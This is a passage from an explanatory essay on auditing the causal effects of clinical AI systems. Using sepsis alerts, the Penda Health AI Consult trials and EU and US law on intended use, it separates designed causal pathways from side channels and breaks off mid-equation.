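# Separating the intended from the incidental causal influence of AI systems on outcomes

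## The auditor's question and a running example

The developer of an AI system usually has an account of how it will change outcomes. A hospital that buys an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, expects the software to scan vital signs and laboratory results and warn a clinician when they look dangerous. The clinician should then order antibiotics earlier than she otherwise would, and more patients should survive. Suppose deaths fall once the alert is running. An auditor, who may be a regulator, a buyer or the hospital's own analyst, still has to ask whether they fell in the way the developer said they would.

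They may not have. Nurses who know that software is scoring every patient may look in on the ward more often, and catch an internal bleed that the software has no means of detecting. The chain of causes through which the developer meant the system to change the outcome is the designed pathway; any other causal route from the system to the same outcome is a side channel. (Computer security uses "side channel" for something else.)

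A side channel ends at the outcome the developer promised to improve, and it can make that outcome better or worse. Nurses who spend time dismissing false alarms, for example, have less time for other patients, and if some of those patients die as a result, their deaths count in the same mortality figure. A side effect, by contrast, is a change in some other outcome, as when an alert leads to more antibiotic prescriptions and resistant bacteria spread.

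A deployment in Nairobi appears to have affected outcomes by both intended and incidental routes. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics, gave about half its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model reads the notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red mark. A red mark opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. The model ran silently for the other half. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Penda and its partner OpenAI, reports that physicians who did not know which visits had the tool found diagnostic errors 16.0% less common and treatment errors 12.7% less common in the group that had it. Part of this improvement seems to have come through the intended route, since the share of visits that ended with a red mark still standing fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. But the share of visits in which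 the first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, while it held at 45–50% among clinicians without the tool. Clinicians with the tool were apparently avoiding mistakes before any warning appeared, which Penda and OpenAI attributed to learning. Part of what they learned may have been to write fuller notes, since the model and the physicians grading the visits saw only the notes. Penda had also appointed peer champions, coached clinicians and told each of them how they ranked against colleagues in heeding red warnings. Such coaching might improve care regardless of the quality of the software's advice.

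### When the total effect is enough

The total effect of a system is the difference in the outcome between deploying it and a reference condition, counting all causal pathways. The reference condition may be no system, the old version or ordinary practice.

The total effect is all an auditor needs when a hospital is deciding whether to keep an alert on the ward where it already runs, with the same staff and training. The hospital wants to know whether patients do better with the alert than without it, and a life saved by a nurse's watchfulness counts as much as any other. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a paper on how to define effects that travel along chosen paths, shows when the total effect is enough, using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or alter what the drug does. The total effect is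 the right quantity for judging how much good the drug does under people's existing aspirin habits. But deciding whether doctors should encourage aspirin during the treatment requires knowing the drug's effect both with and without aspirin.

There is also a practical case against splitting the effect, because even the total can be hard to measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial of AI Consult, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made better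 diagnoses and treatment plans, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). So the panel saw improvement in clinicians' decisions, the middle of the designed pathway, but the trial detected no change in treatment failure, at the end of it. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Dividing such an effect into parts would probably take at least as many.

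It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that a total effect near zero leaves nothing to divide. Two routes may be pulling against each other. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give a simple version of this. They compare clinicians who have had an algorithm's advice on every case with clinicians who have never had it, and break the difference into two terms:

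total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what the advice does for someone who sees it for the first time. The habituation effect is the further difference that repeated exposure makes. The two can have opposite signs, and the remedy depends on which is negative. If the advice helps at first and the benefit then wears off, clinicians may have started to follow it blindly or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing the advice only on cases where it is likely to help. If the advice harms at first and the harm then fades, the remedy is practice before live use or an interface that is easier to learn. Either pattern can produce the same small total effect. This division is based on the user's history of exposure, so it does not exactly match the division between designed pathway and side channel, but a developer who wants to improve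 a system needs some division of this kind. Few trials supply one. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour at all.

Improving a system raises a further difficulty, because the new version's effect may differ from that of the version tested. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, consider a hospital that has run a trial of a sepsis alert and then wants to update the model. Survival depends on whether the alert fires for a given patient and on how much staff trust it, which in turn depends on the model's record of false alarms. An update changes both the alerts and the trust. A hospital that knows only the old version's total effect therefore cannot predict the new version's effect, even for patients for whom both versions give the same output. If the new version fires at a lower threshold,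 it will also flag some patients who would not have set off an alert in either arm of the old trial, so the trial provides no direct evidence of how an alert would affect them. Chen and Oberst show that the old data can still be used to bound the new version's effect, under assumptions such as that better model performance never makes a given alert less useful.

Moving a system to a new site raises much the same problem. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill's total effect depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise have become pregnant. That number varies between societies, but the pill's direct effect on the blood is a stable biological fact that researchers can apply elsewhere. Similarly, an alert that worked mainly by making staff vigilant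 will do little for a hospital whose staff are already vigilant. Unlike the pill's direct effect, however, the alert's intended effect also depends on people, and a hospital that already treats nearly everyone promptly has little to gain from it. Separating the intended from the incidental influence therefore shows which local conditions to check before assuming that a result will hold at a new site.

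Then there is credit and blame. In disputes over discrimination in hiring, Pearl notes, the law is not concerned with whether an applicant's sex affected her qualifications, or with whether qualifications affected the decision. A US appeals court put the central question in 1996 as whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". That is a question about one pathway. A vendor who charges for early treatment, when the gain came from nurses' extra rounds, invites a similar question, since the hospital might have had the extra rounds for less. (Whether an alert saved one particular patient is a separate matter from how an average effect divides.)

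### Some causal vocabulary

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each defining one variable as a function of its direct causes and chance. In Chen and Oberst's account of the sepsis alert, for example, the main equation makes a patient's survival a function of the alert, the patient's vital signs, the AI model's performance and a chance term for everything else. A causal graph shows the same model as a drawing, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, as in alert → antibiotics → survival.

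An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other equations as they were. This differs from observing the value. A barometer that reads "fair" is a good sign of dry weather, but pushing the needle to "fair" will not stop the rain, because the causal graph has no arrow from the needle to the weather.

A potential outcome is what would happen to a given person under a stated condition. Each sepsis patient has one potential outcome with the alert running and another with it off, and the alert's effect on that patient is the difference between them. Because nobody can observe both, researchers compare groups of patients. The comparison is biased when something influences both who gets the alert and how they fare, a problem called confounding.

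Sepsis research provides a clear example. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems in live clinical use. One study, covering five US hospitals, found that adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. But clinicians confirm alerts quickly when the diagnosis is clear and the ward has enough staff, and both help patients survive regardless of the alert. Taj and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious. Another study compared sepsis mortality in two emergency departments before and after deployment and found a fall of 1.9 percentage points. It had no comparison hospital over the same period, so other changes during those months could account for some of the fall.

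Randomisation removes confounding by letting chance decide who gets the system. The groups are then alike on average in everything that preceded the assignment, including how ill the patients were. In a Thai emergency department in the same review, researchers randomised whole shifts to a machine-learning sepsis alert or a conventional rule-based one. The share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour was 68.4% with the new alert and 60.1% with the old. Because the comparison was with another alert, the figures do not show what the system would add where there was none. The staff also knew which alert was running, since it appeared on a shared display. Randomisation does not remove side channels like this one, so any effect the display had on the staff's general alertness is part of the system's total effect, along with the effect of its warnings.

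A mediator is a variable that the system changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Early antibiotics are a mediator on the designed pathway, and staff vigilance is one on a side channel. If the system doesn't change a mediator, it can't affect the outcome through it, so an easy first check for auditors is whether the mediator changed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, lists a study by Scott and colleagues in which decision support for septic shock went live at different sites in random order. The share of patients who received early treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other, and neither the time to antibiotics nor the rate of shock changed materially. If shock had become rarer, the designed pathway could hardly have been the reason, unless the alerts had redirected the same amount of treatment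 towards the patients who needed it most.

When the mediators do change, the problem is that the coin flip randomized only the assignment of the system. Which patients got early antibiotics and which had watchful nurses still depended on confounding factors.

### A sepsis alert with invented numbers

An imaginary hospital makes the problem exact. All the numbers are invented, though the effect on antibiotics is of about the size that the Thai trial found. The reference condition is no alert. Deploying the alert does two things:

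- It raises the share of sepsis patients who get early antibiotics from 50% to 60%. This is the designed pathway.
- It raises the share of patients under vigilant staff from 20% to 60%. This is the side channel.

Once we know whether the alert is running, early antibiotics and vigilance are independent, so knowing that a patient had vigilant staff doesn't help us predict whether the antibiotics came early. (This is a simplification, since vigilant staff on a real ward would probably also treat sooner.) We can therefore find the share of patients in each group by multiplying. Without the alert, for instance, 50% × 80% = 40% of patients get early antibiotics but no vigilance. A patient's risk of death depends only on whether the patient received each of them.

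| Early antibiotics | Vigilant staff | Mortality | Share of patients without the alert | Share of patients with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14% | 40% | 16% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 40% | 24% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| Yes | Yes | 8% | 10% | 36% |

Overall mortality is the average of the four rates, weighted by the shares:

- Without the alert: 0.40 × 14 + 0.40 × 10 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.10 × 8 = 11.40%
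- With the alert: 0.16 × 14 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.36 × 8 = 9.92%

The total effect is a fall of 1.48 percentage points. Among 10,000 sepsis patients, 992 die instead of 1,140, which is 148 fewer deaths.

How many of the 148 should the developer claim for earlier antibiotics? It helps to write the table as a formula. If *a* is the share of patients with early antibiotics and *v* the share with vigilant staff, then mortality in per cent is

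14 − 4*a* − 4*v* + 2*av*

The answer would be easy without the last term, since each route would make its own contribution and the two would add up. The last term is there because vigilant staff would have rescued some of the patients whom early antibiotics save. Early antibiotics therefore cut a patient's risk by 4 points under ordinary staff but by only 2 points under vigilant staff. The benefit of the extra antibiotics depends on how vigilant the staff are, which the alert also changed. An auditor has to choose a level of vigilance at which to measure the antibiotics' effect, and different choices give the developer different shares of the 1.48 points. The two mortality figures can't determine those shares, because mortality could fall from 11.40% to 9.92% whether earlier antibiotics saved all 148 lives or none of them.

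## Establishing which pathway the developer designed

In the invented hospital, we stipulated that early antibiotics are the designed pathway and vigilance is a side channel. A real auditor has to work this out from the developer's documents and conduct before seeing any results. Once the results are known, a developer can easily come to believe that it intended whichever pathway worked.

### Writing the pathway down

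A pathway statement is a short, dated document that the developer, the buyer and the auditor sign before the comparison begins. It names the reference condition. It lists the mediators in the order in which they should change, and gives each a proxy, meaning something that the hospital can record. It also lists every side channel that the parties can think of, and puts each channel in one of four classes:

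- Designed: the developer means the system to work this way and claims the benefit.
- Tolerated: the parties expect the channel and accept it, but its effects do not count towards the developer's claim.
- Prohibited: the channel must stay closed. If it opens, that counts against the system even when patients do better.
- Unclassified: the parties have not decided, or had not thought of the channel when they signed.

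For the sepsis alert, the first half of the statement might look like this:

| Part | Commitment | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference condition | No alert; the software scores patients in the background, without the staff's knowledge | Software log |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days of first meeting the sepsis criteria | Hospital records and death register |
| Mediator 1 | The software warns the treating clinician | Time of the warning |
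| Mediator 2 | The clinician reads the warning | Time at which she opens it |
| Mediator 3 | She orders antibiotics | Time of the order |
| Mediator 4 | The patient gets a first dose within an hour of meeting the criteria | Bedside medication scan |
| Prediction | The share of patients with early antibiotics rises by at least 5 percentage points, and most of the extra early doses go to patients whom the software flagged | Scans matched with the software log |

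The second half covers the channels:

| Channel | Class | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Warning → order → early antibiotics → survival | Designed | The four mediators above |
| Staff know that software is watching and look in on patients more often | Tolerated | Unscheduled checks of vital signs per shift |
| False alarms take nurses away from other patients | Tolerated up to an agreed limit | Share of routine checks that are late |
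| Managers use the score to decide who gets an intensive-care bed | Prohibited | Intensive-care admissions by score, among equally ill patients |
| A clinician whom the alert brings to the bedside also starts fluids sooner | Unclassified | Time of the first infusion |

Some of these entries prevent errors that nobody could correct later. Time is measured from when a patient meets the criteria because, without the alert, there is no alert time to measure from. The criteria use vital signs and laboratory results rather than the recorded diagnosis. An alert may lead doctors to diagnose sepsis in milder cases, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alert saved nobody. The software runs silently in the reference condition, as it did for half of Penda's clinicians, so that the auditor can see which patients it would have flagged. Staff who knew about the silent scoring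 might become more vigilant too, and the comparison would then miss the side channel.

The prediction makes the statement testable. In the invented hospital, the share of patients given early antibiotics rose by 10 points, enough to pass that part of the test. If the share had stayed at 50% while vigilance rose as before, mortality would still have fallen from 11.4% to 10.2%, or 120 fewer deaths among 10,000 patients. The developer could not have claimed credit for any of that reduction.

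### Evidence of intent

Instructions for use state what a product is for, but they may contain little about how it is supposed to help. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, for example, takes up to 22 inputs from a patient's record and places the patient in one of four risk categories. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised it for use alongside other laboratory findings and clinical assessments to help judge whether a patient has sepsis or will progress to it within 24 hours. This describes only the start of a pathway, so an auditor would still have to ask the developer what clinicians should do with the category, and how soon. She also should not assume that the software interrupts anyone, because Clinical Lab Products' *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization* states that "it is not an alert system".

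Marketing materials usually describe outcomes further along the causal chain, such as shorter hospital stays or lives saved, because buyers pay for those outcomes. The steps in between may appear only in sales presentations, so the auditor should request the presentations too.

The optimised objective is the quantity the system was trained to predict or increase, and it can differ from the system's stated purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted future health costs instead of medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients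 selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%. This disparity could have arisen without anyone intending it. The objective is evidence of what the developer built, and the statement should record it beside what the developer meant, because directing care to the most expensive patients is a different first step from directing it to the sickest. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective, which proxies stand for the social goal, and what would happen without automation, which is a reference condition.

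Internal design documents are often the most candid source because they were not written for buyers. They may show that the engineers always counted on the system making staff more vigilant, or that they worried about this effect. The design itself is also evidence. A warning on a shared display, like the one in the Thai trial, can make a whole ward considerably more alert, whereas one sent only to the treating clinician's phone can have little effect on the rest of the staff.

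These sources will sometimes conflict. If the developer advertises earlier treatment in its brochure but describes a plan to keep nurses vigilant in its design documents, the auditor has no good reason to choose one over the other. She can write a separate statement for the advertised pathway and the planned one, and test both.

### Intended purpose and intended use in law

The EU's AI Act defines the intended purpose of a system as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider is, roughly, the company that markets the system under its own name. Under the definition, the evidence of intended purpose is the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a copy of the text with changes marked, shows that the amendments that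 took effect in July 2026 did not change this definition.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if the provider's examples or product positioning promote high-risk uses, even if its terms of service exclude them. A system also counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently rule out such uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The guidelines will not be binding, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November. The high-risk rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

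The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the Act for leaving open whose intention counts, whether anyone must state it in advance, and whether a regulator can infer "oblique intent", which in criminal law usually means foreseeing a result as virtually certain without aiming at it. The first criticism seems overstated, because the definition names the provider. The draft guidelines partly answer the question about oblique intent, since they would treat some foreseeable uses as intended unless the provider clearly excludes them. It remains unclear whether a provider must state its intention before it knows the results.

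American device law accepts a wider range of evidence. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Officials can infer this intent from what these people say, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which they distribute it. The law firm Sidley (2021) lists further evidence that the FDA may consider, including internal company documents, claims that the company never made public, and well-known uses and abuses of the product. An auditor should consider an equally wide range of evidence when establishing which pathway a developer designed.

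However, both bodies of law define a use without specifying the pathway to its benefit. "Identify adult inpatients at risk of sepsis" is compatible with a benefit that comes through antibiotics, fluids or closer monitoring by nurses. The AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so how well an alert performs depends on how the provider words that purpose. An alert intended to identify patients at risk can perform well even if nobody's treatment changes, and one intended to reduce deaths can perform well even if the reduction comes entirely from nurses monitoring patients more closely.

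### A ban that covers effects as well as aims

The AI Act also deals with routes of influence directly. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has been in force since February 2025, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments added two prohibitions to Article 5 and left this one in force.

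According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are likewise not binding, an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary for the ban to apply. In one example, a provider offers a well-being chatbot to help users live healthily. If the chatbot exploits the vulnerabilities of some users, who then exercise without rest or water and suffer heart attacks, the ban can apply even though the provider did not intend this. The Commission also distinguishes the "objective" in Article 5 from the "intended purpose" in Article 3, because a provider that sets out to manipulate people will seldom say so in its instructions for use.

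The ban exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The line between incidental and prohibited manipulation is hard to draw. The ban covers a system that has learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. Whether a particular system aims to manipulate has to be determined by testing it. In practice, much may depend on what the provider could foresee and what it did about it. Harm does not count if it arises from factors outside the system that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

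In a pathway statement, whether a channel is "designed" is therefore a separate question from whether it is "prohibited". A channel that the law forbids belongs under "prohibited" whether or not the developer planned it, and the parties cannot move it to "tolerated" by arguing that nobody intended it.

### Where intent and outcome come apart

In *Freedom to Act* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the event he wanted, yet he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify what kind of chain makes an action intentional.

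Some deviant chains are easy for an auditor to catch. If a nurse walks over to silence an alarm and finds the patient choking, the patient may survive, but no antibiotics were given early, so the case doesn't support the statement's prediction. Others are harder to catch because every mediator changes in the right order. Suppose the software wrongly flags the patient in bed 4. The doctor reads the warning, comes to look, notices that the patient in bed 5 seems septic, and orders antibiotics for him early enough that he survives.

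A common reply to Davidson is that an intention must guide the act, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different act. The equivalent for software is that a different warning would have led to different treatment. If the alert had flagged another patient, that patient would have received the antibiotics. This is why the statement includes the prediction that most of the extra early doses will go to flagged patients. If the extra doses are spread across the ward regardless of the flags, the alert has probably made staff work faster in general, and the content of its warnings has had little effect.

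Auditors need a different test for effects that a developer foresees but does not intend. They can ask whether the developer would think its plan had failed if the effect had not occurred. The maker of the sepsis alert would have been content if antibiotics had arrived sooner and the nurses had stayed exactly as watchful as before, so the change in their vigilance is foreseen but not intended. Similarly, under the American device regulation, a company does not intend an unapproved use of an authorised device merely because it knows that clinicians use the device that way. Developers still have responsibilities for the effects they foresee. The developer can predict that false alarms will take up nurses' time, so the statement allows this channel only up to a limit that the hospital has agreed to.

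Developers may also add a side channel to the intended design after results show that it helped. Suppose the hospital's results show that vigilance prevented most of the deaths, and the developer then advertises its product as a way to make staff more vigilant. The developer may redesign the product around vigilance, but only from the next version on. Vigilance remains a side channel in the results already collected, and in the new statement the developer has to predict its effect on patients nobody has yet studied. Penda and OpenAI face a mild form of this choice, since they could reasonably make the clinicians' learning part of the design of a later version of AI Consult.

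Such a switch might not come to light under the AI Act. Under the Act, a change to a system is a "substantial modification" if, among other things, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it alters the intended purpose. A developer that changes only its explanation of why the product works changes neither the software nor its use, so the dated statement may be the only record of the earlier explanation.

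Finally, a variable on the designed pathway can also affect the outcome in ways the developer did not design. For example, a nurse who comes to the bedside to hang an early dose of antibiotics may notice an internal bleed in time to save the patient. She is there because of the early dose, which is on the designed pathway, but the drug plays no part in the rescue. If the statement listed only "early antibiotics" as a mediator, the rescue would be attributed to the developer's design. The statement should therefore specify arrows as well as variables. It should show that antibiotics → infection under control → survival is designed, and that antibiotics → nurse at the bedside → bleed found → survival is not.

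### Does the pathway depend on the drawing?

A sceptic can object that the distinction between intended and incidental influence isn't causal. Two developers could install identical software on identical wards, one hoping to get antibiotics to patients sooner and the other hoping to make nurses more watchful. The structural causal model and the data would be the same in both cases. Intent makes no difference to what the system does once it is running, so no analysis of outcomes can reveal which pathway the developer intended.

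We look for the developer's intent in documents because a causal model does not identify which pathway was intended. The model estimates how much of an effect passes along a route once somebody has named the route. Clinical trials similarly rely on researchers to name the primary outcome, such as survival at 30 days, because nothing in a patient's body identifies it. Naming it in advance prevents researchers from later promoting whichever outcome happened to improve.

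The choice of variables is a more serious difficulty. If the graph has a single mediator called "attention to patients", which covers both early antibiotics and vigilance, all 148 deaths that the alert prevents lie on the designed pathway. If the graph shows the two separately, only the deaths prevented by early antibiotics do. The alert brings early antibiotics to 1,000 more patients in every 10,000. If this raises each patient's chance of survival by 2 to 4 percentage points, the extra antibiotics alone would prevent 20 to 40 deaths. Both graphs are accurate, but the developer gets at least three times as much credit under the first.

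Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, warns against treating path-specific effects as the independent contributions of separate paths, even when the causal graph is settled. A path-specific effect is the result of letting a change pass along some paths and not others, and it can depend on which change is considered. For example, switching an alert on and switching it off may have effects of different sizes. The pathway statement should therefore specify the direction of the change, which for the sepsis alert is from no alert to alert.

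Committing in advance removes the worst of the problem, because the developer has to choose its variables before it knows which choice will make it look good. EU law already contains a related obligation. From December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments. Ragnedda and Ruiu would like the template to include a question about using no AI instead.

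A developer could still commit in advance to a mediator as broad as "better care", which would cover almost any route to survival. The auditor should reject such a mediator unless the developer also specifies a proxy for it and a prediction that could fail even if patients did better. "More patients get antibiotics within an hour" is such a prediction, unlike "care improves".

Some disagreements will remain. In the sepsis statement, fluids are unclassified because the parties could not agree whether "early treatment" meant only antibiotics or everything a clinician does on reaching the bedside. The auditor can then draw a graph for each reading, estimate the effect of the designed pathway under each, and publish both estimates, explaining that they differ in whether fluids count as part of the design. If the effect is large under both readings, the dispute hardly matters to a buyer. If it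 is large only when fluids are included, the buyer can ask the developer whether the system was designed to prompt clinicians to give them.

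## Ways of holding the other pathways fixed

To isolate the sepsis alert's designed pathway, the auditor must hold staff vigilance (the off-path variable) fixed. She can do this in several ways, which give different results.

In the invented hospital, almost every answer comes from four mortality figures. Two of them, 11.40% without the alert and 9.92% with it, have already appeared. The other two are for hypothetical wards in which only one of the two changes took place. They come from the formula 14 − 4*a* − 4*v* + 2*av*, with one share set to its value with the alert and the other to its value without it.

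| | 20% of patients under vigilant staff (as without the alert) | 60% under vigilant staff (as with the alert) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% get early antibiotics (as without the alert) | 11.40% | 10.20% |
| 60% get early antibiotics (as with the alert) | 11.04% | 9.92% |

The extra antibiotics lower mortality by 0.36 points in the first column and by 0.28 in the second.

For the exact definitions, let *Y* be 1 if a patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, so mortality is the average of *Y* over all patients, written E[*Y*]. *Y*(1, *v*) is the patient's outcome with the alert running and vigilance set to *v*, where 1 means vigilant staff and 0 means ordinary staff. *Y*(0, *v*) is the same without the alert. *V*(0) is the value *v* would take for this patient without the alert, and *V*(1) is the value it would take with the alert. Effects on mortality are negative when the alert saves lives, but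 it is easier to talk about the size of the fall.

### One level for everybody

A controlled effect compares the two conditions while the off-path variable is set to one chosen value for every patient:

controlled effect at *v* = E[*Y*(1, *v*)] − E[*Y*(0, *v*)]

When nobody is vigilant, the alert lowers mortality by 0.40 percentage points, because it brings early antibiotics to 10% of patients and cuts each of those patients' risk of death by 4 points. When everybody is vigilant, it lowers mortality by only 0.20 points.

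Pearl calls this a prescriptive effect, and it suits decisions in which somebody will actually impose the chosen value. If the hospital makes hourly checks compulsory for all sepsis patients, and the checks amount to vigilance, mortality will be 9.0% without the alert and 8.8% with it. The alert is then worth 0.20 points. (The rule alone would prevent 240 deaths among 10,000 patients, compared with 148 for the alert, if the hospital could find the nurses.)

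If nobody will impose a single level, it is hard to say which controlled effect matters. The figure of 0.40 describes a ward where no patient has vigilant staff, but one patient in five had them before the alert arrived. Weinberger points out in *Path-Specific Effects* that there are as many controlled effects as there are values of the variable, and picking one to represent the pathway seems arbitrary.

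The total effect minus a controlled effect is called the portion eliminated, and it measures how much of the system's effect disappears when the off-path variable is fixed. When the hospital introduces compulsory checks, the benefit of having the alert drops from 1.48 points to 0.20, so the rule eliminates 1.28. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) shows that this remainder can differ from zero even when the system has no effect on the off-path variable, so it does not measure the side channel. If the alert had left vigilance at 20%, the total effect would be 0.36 points, all of it from antibiotics. Subtracting the controlled effect of 0.20 would still attribute 0.16 points, or 16 deaths among 10,000 patients, to a side channel that did not exist. The remainder appears because antibiotics do less good when staff are vigilant, and subtraction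 can't distinguish that from a change in vigilance.

### Each patient's own level

A natural effect lets the off-path variable differ between patients, and keeps it for each patient at the value it would have had in a stated condition. If that condition is the ward without the alert,

natural effect = E[*Y*(1, *V*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *V*(0))]

The first term, 11.04%, is mortality on a ward where the alert runs but every patient has the staff they would have had without it. The second, 11.40%, is ordinary mortality without the alert. The designed pathway therefore lowers mortality by 0.36 percentage points. Replacing *V*(0) with *V*(1) in both terms holds vigilance at its deployed level instead, and the reduction is then 0.28 percentage points.

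Some papers call 0.36 a "natural direct effect", although the designed pathway runs through antibiotics. "Direct" here means only that the effect does not pass through the variable held fixed.

Pearl gives an example in which the controlled and natural effects differ. A patient takes aspirin if and only if he is on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural effect on him, apart from its effect through the aspirin, is zero, because without the drug he would have taken no aspirin and the drug would not have worked. The controlled effect with aspirin set to a normal dose is not zero.

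The natural effect is the right one for a developer who wants to remove a side channel. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, and the manufacturer wants to eliminate the headaches and needs to know whether the drug will still work. Patients would still take varying amounts of aspirin for other reasons, so fixing everyone's aspirin at a single dose would not represent them. The sepsis vendor would be in the same position if it moved its warnings from a shared display to the treating doctor's phone. Assuming that nurses no longer noticed the alert at all, a fifth of patients would still have vigilant staff for reasons unrelated to it. The alert would then prevent 36 deaths among 10,000 patients instead of 148.

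In simple models, as Pearl shows, the natural effect is an average of the controlled effects, weighted by how common each level of the off-path variable is in the stated condition:

- Vigilance as it was without the alert: 80% × 0.40 + 20% × 0.20 = 0.36
- Vigilance as it is with the alert: 40% × 0.40 + 60% × 0.20 = 0.28

This shortcut depends on an assumption about individual patients. *Y*(1, *V*(0)) is a cross-world quantity because it combines what would happen to one patient with the alert and without it, and nobody can observe both. For the invented hospital, we have to assume that the patients who get early antibiotics because of the alert would have had vigilant staff without it as often as anyone else, which is 20% of the time. The natural effect would be 0.20 if all of them would have had vigilant staff anyway, and 0.40 if none of them would. The shares and the death rates on the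 two real wards could be the same in all three cases, so it is a serious question whether we can learn a natural effect from data at all.

### A level drawn at random

An interventional effect avoids asking what would have happened to the same patient in two conditions. It gives each patient a level of the off-path variable drawn at random from the distribution in a stated condition, usually among patients with the same recorded characteristics, such as age. If *G*(0) is a random draw from the levels of vigilance found without the alert,

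interventional effect = E[*Y*(1, *G*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *G*(0))]

A ward manager could assign vigilant staff by lottery to 20% of patients, first on a ward with the alert and then on one without it. In the invented hospital, the difference is 0.36 points no matter which patients get antibiotics because of the alert, since the lottery doesn't depend on who they are.

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains why researchers use interventional effects. A system often changes another variable that affects both the off-path variable and the outcome. Natural effects then generally can't be estimated, even if the researchers have measured that variable, but interventional effects still can.

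The disadvantage is that real wards do not hold lotteries. Nurses watch the patients who look worst. The interventional effects of the designed pathway and the side channel add up to the difference between two lottery wards,

E[*Y*(1, *G*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *G*(0))],

where *G*(1) is a draw from the levels of vigilance found with the alert. Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, counts this as a limitation, since the sum may not equal the ordinary total effect. The two agree in the invented hospital only because vigilance there has nothing to do with which patients get antibiotics or how ill they are.

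### Choosing links instead of variables

Holding a whole variable fixed is too blunt when the variable lies on the designed pathway and on another route as well. The pathway statement left one such case open: a clinician whom the alert brings to the bedside orders antibiotics, but she may also start fluids sooner. If the parties decide that fluids are not part of the design, the auditor has to separate these two routes:

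- alert → clinician at bedside → antibiotics → survival
- alert → clinician at bedside → fluids → survival

Keeping the clinician away from the bedside would close both.

Pearl solves this by switching off links, the arrows of the causal graph, instead of fixing variables. The analyst chooses the links that make up the pathway of interest. In each equation of the structural causal model, she divides the direct causes into those that arrive by a chosen link and those that arrive by an excluded one. She then replaces the equation *f* with a new one:

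*f*\*(chosen causes, excluded causes) = *f*(chosen causes, excluded causes at their reference values)

An excluded link thus carries the value it would have carried in the reference condition, whatever the system does. The path-specific effect is the total effect of switching on the system in this modified model. For the alert, with antibiotics counted as part of the design and fluids not, the equations become:

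- bedside = *f*(alert)
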